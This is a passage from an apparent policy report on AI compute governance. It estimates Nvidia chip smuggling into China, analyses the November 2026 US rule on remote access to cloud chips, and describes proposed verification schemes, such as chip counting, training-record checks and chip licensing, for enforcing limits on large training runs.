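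The import total, the lower count on site, the criminal investigation and the blacklisting are on record, but no authority has established that Megaspeed's chips reached China. The US government already had suspicions in 2024, so a failure to detect anything can't explain why the listing took so long. The listing came only after news of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive had turned the case into a public scandal. The Commerce Department had put no company on the Entity List since October 2025. The Straits Times also cites a June Reuters report that Washington was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

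### Estimating the total

Much smuggling leaves no public trace, so any estimate of the total depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two Monte Carlo simulations of the same flow, one covering diversion and the other covering resale inside China. Each simulation repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the result, which produces a range of estimates.

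Epoch AI's diversion model starts with twelve alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that. To adjust the total, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and discounts the whole list by about a further 20% because some reports may be inaccurate. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, for which its median guess is 25%.

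At the middle of each range, three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the Megaspeed gap and all of the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. The discount reduces this to about 150,000, and dividing by 25% gives a rough estimate of about 610,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. The same rough calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. No data on chip smuggling can establish the rate, so Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, while a note gives 10 to 60%.

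Applying one rate to every case is debatable. It implies that for every $2.5 billion scheme in the news, smugglers have moved about another three times that amount unnoticed. Very large schemes may be easier to detect than small ones because they involve more people and paperwork. If so, the model overstates the total. However, the Supermicro scheme allegedly ran for about two years, and the public learned of it only in 2026.

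The resale model doesn't require an estimate of how much diversion is detected, but it relies on other guesses. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each one sells, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year.

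It allows for larger sales between April and July 2025, when the US government also stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months. Finally, the model adds chips that buyers import directly, assuming that vendors handle about 82% of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

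Epoch AI averages the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined interval is narrower than either model's interval, partly because a high draw from one offsets a low draw from the other. That extra precision would be justified if the two bodies of evidence were independent, but they overlap. The *Financial Times* repeatedly found Supermicro's products on the Chinese black market, and some of them may be the servers in the indictment.

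The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated the extent of chip smuggling during 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
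| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher largely because it assumes that smugglers moved newer, faster chips. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more of the older H100s. The agreement between the three sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method.

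The median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, which is roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, they would provide most of China's computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is generally legal. It covers only the period through 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the recent prosecutions have reduced smuggling since then.

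### What trade records can show

Investigators can also look for diversion in customs declarations. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data from Southeast Asia and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips.

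C4ADS also found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They usually bought the chips as part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

These sums are far smaller than the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and considers its totals almost certainly too low. The Supermicro servers allegedly left for China in unmarked boxes, and anyone who hides a box's contents from the courier is unlikely to declare them accurately to customs. Trade data are more useful for totals. Megaspeed's imports are visible because it brought the chips in legally, and investigators could compare those imports with the chips in its data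 centres.

### Closing the leaks

Sellers have the earliest chance to stop a diversion. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. But compliance staff depend on documents the customer provides, and in the Supermicro case prosecutors allege that the company's own executives helped forge them.

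Government end-use checks, in which officers visit the buyer to see the goods, give independent evidence, but there are few officers to make them. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. More officers would help most if they tested the machines as well as looking at them, and if they made repeat visits, since a single visit only establishes where the servers were that day.

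Customs seizures have caught small consignments. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, a sham property company allegedly got 400 older A100 chips into China through Thailand and Malaysia before law enforcement stopped two more shipments, of ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. American customs officers are badly placed to do more, because the first leg of a diversion is usually a legal export to a third country. The illegal leg starts in places such as Malaysia, where only the local government can inspect the cargo. Some of these governments have begun to act. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

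Penalties may not be large enough to deter companies. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China. If authorities catch a quarter of all smuggling, fines at that rate average half the value of the smuggled goods, which is no more than the profit from reselling them at 1.5 times the manufacturer's price. Individuals have more to fear, since conspiring to violate the export controls carries up to 20 years in prison.

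A chip registry like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would reveal gaps like Megaspeed's sooner, because every importer would have a list of chips to account for and an inspector could ask to see any of them. Stickers can be removed with a hair dryer, so the identifier has to be inside the chip, where an inspector can read it electronically. Even then, the registry would record only the last owner who reported truthfully.

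Location verification would let the chip supply some of that evidence. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply would not show that the chip was far away, because networks add their own delays.

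A dummy server could not answer such a request, but neither could a real chip that its owner has disconnected, so the method shows that a chip is missing but not where it went. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key from the chip, which a state laboratory might be able to do. A missing reply would still give a seller or regulator reason to send an inspector and stop further deliveries. If that had happened in the Supermicro case, the smuggling might have ended after the first few shipments.

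The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for export-controlled chips. It was one of several bills on AI and export controls pending in May 2026, according to Gerut. Even if it becomes law, it will not locate the chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install an update that reports their location.

### Why a small leak matters more in a slowdown

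If 3% of the world's computing power leaks to Chinese developers, it helps them but leaves American companies far ahead, so export controls can still serve their purpose. A leak of that size is too large for a compute threshold, because a single project could use smuggled chips to exceed it.

By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips would fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100e each (90% interval: 29 to 160 sites). Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to start failing at sites of about that size.

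Each of these sites would exceed the strictest threshold within days but would need years to reach the loosest. Even ordinary black-market sales could supply enough chips to exceed the strictest threshold. One Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Running at half speed, 300 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in eleven weeks.

Under the loosest limit, scattered chips matter much less, and the danger is one buyer collecting a great many. The Supermicro case suggests that one smuggling scheme could supply enough. If a single project had all the servers Company-1 bought and ran them at half speed, it would pass 10^27 FLOP in about five and a half months.

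If a worldwide agreement restricted new chips to monitored data centres, a firm with a rented warehouse, like Company-1, could not buy them. China's government would also have to ban the sales it now permits. That would close the open market, but reporters and researchers would find it harder to estimate any remaining trade.

The smuggled chips already in China would be hard to account for from the first day. Their owners could declare them without admitting to a crime under Chinese law, but foreign inspectors would have little to check the declarations against, because the sales records list buyers in other countries. If the owners declared 600,000 H100e, nobody outside China could tell whether that was nearly all of the smuggled chips or less than half.

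## Cloud providers: the US rule of November 2026 on remote access

Until November 2026, US export law did not forbid Chinese developers from renting Nvidia's best chips in other countries, so they could use the chips without smuggling them. The US government has now tried to stop this by making data centre operators responsible for who uses their chips. A slowdown would require cloud providers to take the same responsibility for every large customer, whatever its nationality.

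### How renting stayed legal

Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in China have needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The export-control agency BIS confirmed in guidance that the requirement extends to their foreign subsidiaries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But it applied only to transfers of the chips themselves. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy an Nvidia server with these chips, but not to rent access to one.

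Chinese companies used this freedom on a large scale. Tencent got access to about 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan through a $1.2 billion deal. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rents chips in Southeast Asia. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100 equivalents abroad, which is 1.5 times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The rental figure is rough because neither side has to publish these contracts.

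In August 2026, the US government was also still working out how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew attention to these rentals.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Commerce Department made its first serious attempt in January 2024, when it proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to establish who their foreign customers were and who owned them. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions in January 2025. Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have left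 out much of the trade described above, because a Malaysian or Japanese company with its own Nvidia chips is neither an American provider nor a reseller of one.

The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would amend the law to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a post for the research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as upcoming legislation on 4 December. If the Senate does not pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

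A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set a narrower duty for chips that American companies may sell to China under licence. The final buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A company in China must therefore screen its own customers on behalf of the US government, and it has little reason to do so thoroughly.

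### Who needs a licence now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself. The rule instead requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to a covered company. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking questions.

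A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A data centre must therefore trace a customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent, even if the customer itself is based in, for example, Singapore. It must also check for indirect control, which a list of shareholders may not reveal. The rule covers indirect access too, so renting to a middleman does not exempt a data centre.

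The licence requirement continues after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying a significant amount of computing to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The requirement also covers chips built into a foreign-made machine. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this rule has no such exemption.

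"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 times 16), so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 200 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which would fill 25 servers. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan have a combined TPP of about 45 times the limit.

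BIS counts the computing at a single data centre or across "linked" ones, meaning sites that the operator runs as one system, sharing work and copying data between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to covered customers from the rest.

The rule also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The exemption does not appear to cover the rule on data centres. An American cloud company in Malaysia could import chips for local use without a licence, but would need one to rent a thousand of them to ByteDance.

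The data-centre licence exempts one kind of computing, "commercial recommender systems", which pick products for shoppers or videos for social media users. This could become a large loophole, because ByteDance and Tencent run some of the world's biggest recommender systems and the same chips can train a language model. A provider would have to know what the chips were doing, not just who was renting them.

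Data centres that already served covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", meaning they would receive no more chips. The rule also tightens checks on chip foundries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the US government never enforced. The repeal ends that system's control on exporting model weights, so a developer that trains a model abroad can take the weights home without breaching that control.

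BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves. The politics around the rule make this hard to predict. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. On the day the rule came out, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. He has suggested that his Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

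The new control also seems not to apply when Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Texas, even if a Chinese company rents that chip, because no export takes place. The Remote Access Security Act matters partly because it would give BIS authority over the access itself. A slowdown would need that kind of authority, because most of the computing it would have to restrict is in the United States and serves American developers.

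### What a provider can see

Cloud companies collect much of what an enforcement agency would want to know, because they need it to run their business. They know the name on the account, the bank that pays, the model and number of chips, and the length of the rental. A know-your-customer (KYC) check also identifies the owners behind the account.

The activity of the chips can also indicate whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. During training, all the chips in a cluster calculate one step, exchange their results and begin the next step together. This produces heavy bursts of traffic between the chips at regular intervals, and power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. From time to time, the cluster saves a copy of the whole model to storage. Chips that answer users' questions with a finished model work in small groups, exchange most of their data with the outside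 world and are busiest when the users are awake.

These patterns make a large training run hard to mistake for a website, but they don't prove that a customer is training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results. Much of the time goes to generating answers, so from outside it looks partly like ordinary use. A customer trying to hide a training run could also add meaningless traffic or even out its power use, though this would slow the run somewhat. And a provider that leases out a whole building may see little beyond the site's electricity use and the traffic on the cable leaving it.

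Without reading the customer's data or code, the provider cannot tell what a model is for, whether a month of heavy use was one large training run or fifty small experiments, or whether the customer began with an existing model. Few customers would let a provider read their files, and some encrypt their work to prevent it. Technical methods for proving what a chip has computed might settle these questions, but a provider can do a lot with billing records alone.

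### From a FLOP limit to a bill

One H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour at full rated speed. Dividing a compute threshold by that number gives the minimum chip-hours needed to reach it. The table also gives the chip-hours at half speed, which is closer to real training, and assumes an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100-hours at full speed | H100-hours at half speed | Bill at half speed |
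|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 281,000 | 562,000 | $1.1 million |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| 10^27 | 281 million | 562 million | $1.1 billion |

Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a customer rents 512 H100s for 30 days. The bill is for 368,640 chip-hours, or about $740,000. The chips could have performed 1.3 × 10^24 operations at full speed, which is over the limit, but only 6.6 × 10^23 at half speed. The provider therefore can't tell from the bill whether the customer broke the rule. But it knows from the size of the order that the customer could break it, which is reason enough to ask for an explanation before the month begins.

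A customer that trains with 16-bit numbers can't reach the computing threshold in fewer than 281,000 chip-hours. But H100s work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and some developers train partly in 8 bits. A cautious regulator would therefore set the trigger at about 140,000 chip-hours, or use a measure of computing that accounts for the length of the numbers, as TPP does.

The same customer would not need a licence under the American rule, even if it were Chinese, because its 512 chips have a total TPP of about 8.1 million, well below the limit of 12 million. BIS limits how much computing power a customer can use at once but not for how long, so a slowdown rule would have to count chip-hours as well as chips. With 758 H100s, just under the limit, a customer running at half speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in 31 days and 10^25 in about ten months, but would need about 85 years to reach 10^27.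 BIS's cut-off is therefore far stricter than the loosest slowdown proposals require, but slightly too lenient for the strictest.

In rough outline, the provider would check the customer's identity and ownership when the account opens. If a reservation reaches the threshold, the provider would ask for the developer's permit, as in the scheme the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, and refuse the order if there is none. It would also keep a running total for each customer, report it to the regulator, and stop the job if the total gets close to the permitted amount.

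A provider can stop a training job in minutes, faster than any other enforcement measure, but the partly trained model survives. Developers save copies during training to recover from faults, and a customer that had moved the latest copy elsewhere could resume training with another provider. To stop the whole project, the first provider would have to freeze the customer's storage along with the chips and warn the regulator at once.

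### Ways round the provider

Shell companies are the obvious way to defeat an ownership check. A Chinese developer could have a businessman in Singapore set up a company with no Chinese shareholders and rent the chips in its name. A provider that looks only at the company register would find no Chinese owner. It might do better to ask how a company with four employees can pay for a thousand chips, or where its engineers log in from, though a customer can disguise the login location with a relay server.

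A worldwide slowdown would remove this reason to use a shell company, but if it capped each customer's computing, a developer could still use shells to get around the cap by dividing its work among several companies that seem unrelated. Providers would still have to find out who was behind those companies to add up their usage.

Splitting the work among providers is easier still, because a developer can use them one after another and carry the saved model from each to the next. With 2,048 H100s at half speed, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after four months. If it spent each month with a different provider, none of the four could suspect a breach from its own bill, because even at full speed a month's work would come to only about half the limit. The American rule has the same weakness because it counts the computing at one data centre or a linked group. A Chinese company could apparently rent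 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers, 14,000 in total, without any of them needing a licence.

The remedy is to have providers send their totals to one office that can add them up. This has a precedent, since banks in most countries already report suspicious payments to a central agency. It would work well within one country but much less well across borders, because each government would have to share its companies' customer records with rivals.

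Some providers will not cooperate. The United States can put pressure on any company that wants more Nvidia chips, wherever it is, so the threat of "future export restrictions" might work in Malaysia or Japan. The threat has little effect on a provider that already has enough chips or buys from Huawei. BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and to consider import restrictions or tighter chip controls against them. China is already under tighter chip controls, so nothing in the rule would make a Chinese cloud company turn away a Chinese developer.

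Many of the largest developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, train on chips they own, so no separate provider can enforce the limit on them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are also providers that build their own models. If providers enforced the limit, Google would be monitoring its own usage. A regulator would need someone else to do that, perhaps an outside auditor with access to the same usage records. Inspectors who can enter a data centre would be even better placed to do it.

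Even an independent provider may not want to find violations by its customers. A small cloud company can depend on one or two tenants for most of its income, and it may have borrowed to buy chips for them, so closing one account could bankrupt it. Banks are also tempted to overlook violations by rich customers, and governments have responded with heavy fines and personal liability for compliance officers. Cloud providers would need to face similar penalties. Megaspeed, which rented computing power to Chinese companies and allegedly also diverted chips, shows why regulators should not assume that providers will cooperate.

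### The first weeks of the rule

Suppliers and lenders reacted before BIS had to enforce the rule. By early December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and banks paused related loans.

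The figure mixes delays with cancellations, and some of the business will probably resume once companies have their licences. It is also unclear how much of it involved Chinese customers, since the five-country licence affects local ones too. But the reaction suggests that lenders could help with enforcement. A data centre with thousands of chips needs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a bank worried about its loan will ask about the tenant before it pays out. BIS could not send inspectors to as many sites as lenders could check this way.

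SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training at home and using foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. By the firm's count, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which gives these developers hardware to train on at home.

### Objections from industry and host countries

Providers' first complaint is about the work. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, expected in August that controls on remote access would add to the compliance burden of cloud and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. Tracing a customer's owner through several jurisdictions is a real burden for a company that has never done it. But a licence is required only from about 760 H100s, and a customer renting that many at $2 an hour per chip pays about $13 million a year. Few customers are that large, and a thorough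 check on each would cost a tiny fraction of what they pay.

The complaint about fairness is stronger. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual notice and public comment. Comments on the finished rule are open until 19 January 2027. Companies that had signed contracts when renting was legal got 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "contestable" claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal. The best defence of the speed is that Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 controls. Customers cannot stockpile rented computing in the same way, but with enough warning they could have rushed through their largest training runs.

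Malaysia and its neighbours have courted data centres, but the rule makes their companies apply to Washington for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without a licence. Earlier protests of this kind had some effect. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid objections from industry and from American partners and allies. The new rule is narrower, and BIS can point to a documented history of diversion in the region. Still, a slowdown would need these governments' cooperation, since only they can send officers into data centres on their territory, and threatening them with import restrictions is a poor way to win it.

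The most important objection to the rule, at least as a way to slow AI development, is that cutting off a customer also means losing the ability to monitor it. When a Chinese developer rents 15,000 chips in Japan, a Japanese company knows how many it uses and can switch them off. If the developer moves the work to smuggled or Huawei chips in China, no foreign government can monitor its use or switch off the chips. Supporters of the rule can answer that the developer will have less computing power there, because chips in China are scarce. That is a good answer if the goal is to help the United States compete, but a government that wants to know about every large training run might do better to let the rental continue and require the provider to report it. The rule allows this, because BIS could approve a licence on condition that the data centre records and reports the customer's chip-hours.

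## Inspecting declared data centres: two verification designs of 2025

Developers that own their chips have no cloud provider to watch them, so inspectors would have to do it. If the inspectors work for a rival government, the developer will fear theft and its own government will fear spying. Two papers from July 2025 describe how inspections could work despite these fears. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, looks for a way to check any computation in a data centre, even secret military work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, describes six separate ways to catch a violation. It considers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

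Both papers assume that the host government may be cheating. They reach similar conclusions, but Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI verification, co-wrote both, so neither fully confirms the other.

### Counting chips and metering power

Some inspections could begin at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that owners first declare how many chips they have and where they are. Inspectors would then visit each declared site, count its chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. They could also switch on a random sample of servers to rule out dummies, and fit each cabinet with a seal that breaks if anyone opens the cabinet. Baker and colleagues add visits during construction to check for hidden rooms.

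The number of chips at a site sets an upper bound on how much computation it could have done. A site with 3,000 H100s would need more than ten years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, so under the loosest proposed limit, inspectors would only need to count its chips, unless it was working with other sites. The same site would reach 10^24 FLOP in four days, so under the strictest limit, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

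Electricity meters show whether chips are running and roughly how hard, but they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often using power data to detect training would raise false alarms.

### The Oxford design: checking work without reading it

The records of a training run contain a developer's most valuable secrets, including the weights, the data and the code. Harack and colleagues want developers to prove what they computed without showing these secrets to anyone. In their design, the developer prepares a training plan that sets out the data, the algorithm and the starting weights. During the run, it keeps a transcript that includes copies of the weights as they change.

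Inspectors receive a cryptographic commitment to each of these files, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but changing a single character of the file would change the string. If the developer later substitutes another file, its string will not match the original.

A matching commitment proves only that the file has not changed since the commitment was made. A developer could commit to the records of a harmless training run while its chips did something else, so the commitments have to come from hardware that handles the real data. One option is confidential computing, a feature of the H100 and some other chips, which keeps data secret even from the chip's owner and lets the chip sign a statement of which program it ran. The other is to put special devices in the network equipment to calculate commitments for all traffic between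 machines. Inspectors would then have to make sure that no data travelled by another route.

The checks take place in a neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together. The developer sends its files there in encrypted form. A program confirms that they match the commitments, tests whether the work was allowed and releases only the result. To check a compute threshold, for example, it could multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, then by six, which is a standard approximation. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the strictest limit and below the others. The inspectors' tests can also stay secret, so the developer cannot prepare for them.

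Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months, because older chip factories could make them. New features inside AI chips would take years. But they also say nobody knows how difficult or expensive the network devices would be at scale, so a few months looks optimistic for the whole system. Overall, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

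### The RAND design: accounting for every chip-hour

In the RAND design, companies declare their large clusters and how they use them. Sensitive files go only to a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors supply and operate its chips, while the host controls the room around it, limits how much data can leave and checks people as they leave.

To check a declared training run, the inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at random. They start from the earlier one, repeat the training steps between them and compare the result with the later one. Small differences are normal because chips may round numbers in a different order each time.

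The computing for this is cheap. Repeating 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run on H100s at half their peak speed takes about 56,000 chip-hours, or $112,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. A trusted cluster of 100 chips could do it in a little over three weeks. If 5% of the segments were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

However, random checks are poor at finding a rare fault. A developer could join records from two genuine training runs and present them as one. If the join is in one segment out of 1,000, the same 60 checks have only a 6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose testing every segment with methods that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The developer would also have to start from verifiably random weights and use its data in a verifiably random order, which makes a false history harder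 to construct. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and new kinds of forgery may defeat them.

Even if every declared run is genuine, the site may also have done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the chip-hours the site used with those its declared work should have taken. This is difficult because a chip's useful output can be anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its rated speed.

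Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. It declares 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is what the chips would do at 40% of full speed. If the inspectors think a skilled team could have reached 50%, the declared work would have needed only 17.3 million chip-hours. The other 4.3 million would be enough for a secret run of about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than seven times the strictest limit but under 1% of the loosest. The inspectors cannot tell whether the site hid such a run or was just inefficient.

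More detailed measurements would reduce this uncertainty. Sensors could record each chip's power use, and network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between servers. At 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so only a small part of the data could be kept. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced and closely guarded parts of the server.

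Sensors and taps provide two of the six layers, security features inside the chips provide a third, and the other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper named 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper 1,254, so many people might notice a large violation. Baker and colleagues would have employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. This could start sooner than most technical checks but would work less well against a small, loyal team, or once AI systems do more of the engineering.

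### Telling permitted use from forbidden training

People could probably keep using existing models during a slowdown, so inspectors would have to distinguish chips that answer users' questions from identical chips that train a new model. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to rely on alone.

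Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving users, because the chips may spend most of their time generating attempts at tasks, much as they generate answers for users, and only the rest adjusting the model's weights. If generating attempts took four-fifths of the computing, only 2 × 10^24 FLOP of a 10^25 FLOP project would be recognisable as training. A threshold that counted only the weight adjustments would therefore let a developer use five times as much computing as intended. Aguirre's proposal avoids this by counting all the computing behind a model's output.

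The check on training records is also weaker when the model writes data during training, because inspectors cannot fix the order of that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest, as an untested possibility, examining how the model generates the data.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the rest of the site. That link can carry answers to users, which are small. But groups training a model together ordinarily have to exchange adjustments to the whole model. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes, so each transfer would take almost four hours at 10 megabytes per second.

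Reinforcement learning could partly get around this limit. Separate groups could generate attempts, send back only the text, and occasionally receive a copy of the new weights. The slow link would delay the project, but probably less than it would delay ordinary training.

Verifying the permitted use may be better than looking for training. If a site may run only approved models, inspectors can hold a commitment to each model's weights. They would rerun a random sample of the site's logged questions on the approved model and compare its answers with the logged ones. Baker and colleagues think exact matches are feasible if the model calculates in whole numbers and the site records its random choices. Storing the logs would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, though users may object to anyone keeping their questions.

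Under this rule, reinforcement learning would be easier to catch, because the answers would start to differ once the developer changed the weights. But a developer could save answers from an approved model and use them to train another model elsewhere. Inspectors would also face thousands of legitimate versions if customers were allowed to fine-tune approved models.

### Licences, locks and shutdown

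Chips could also enforce the rule themselves. With offline licensing, each chip needs a new digital licence from time to time. In one design Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. If the chip had a reliable counter, a licence could also cover a fixed number of operations. Nvidia designed the H100's existing counters for finding faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them.

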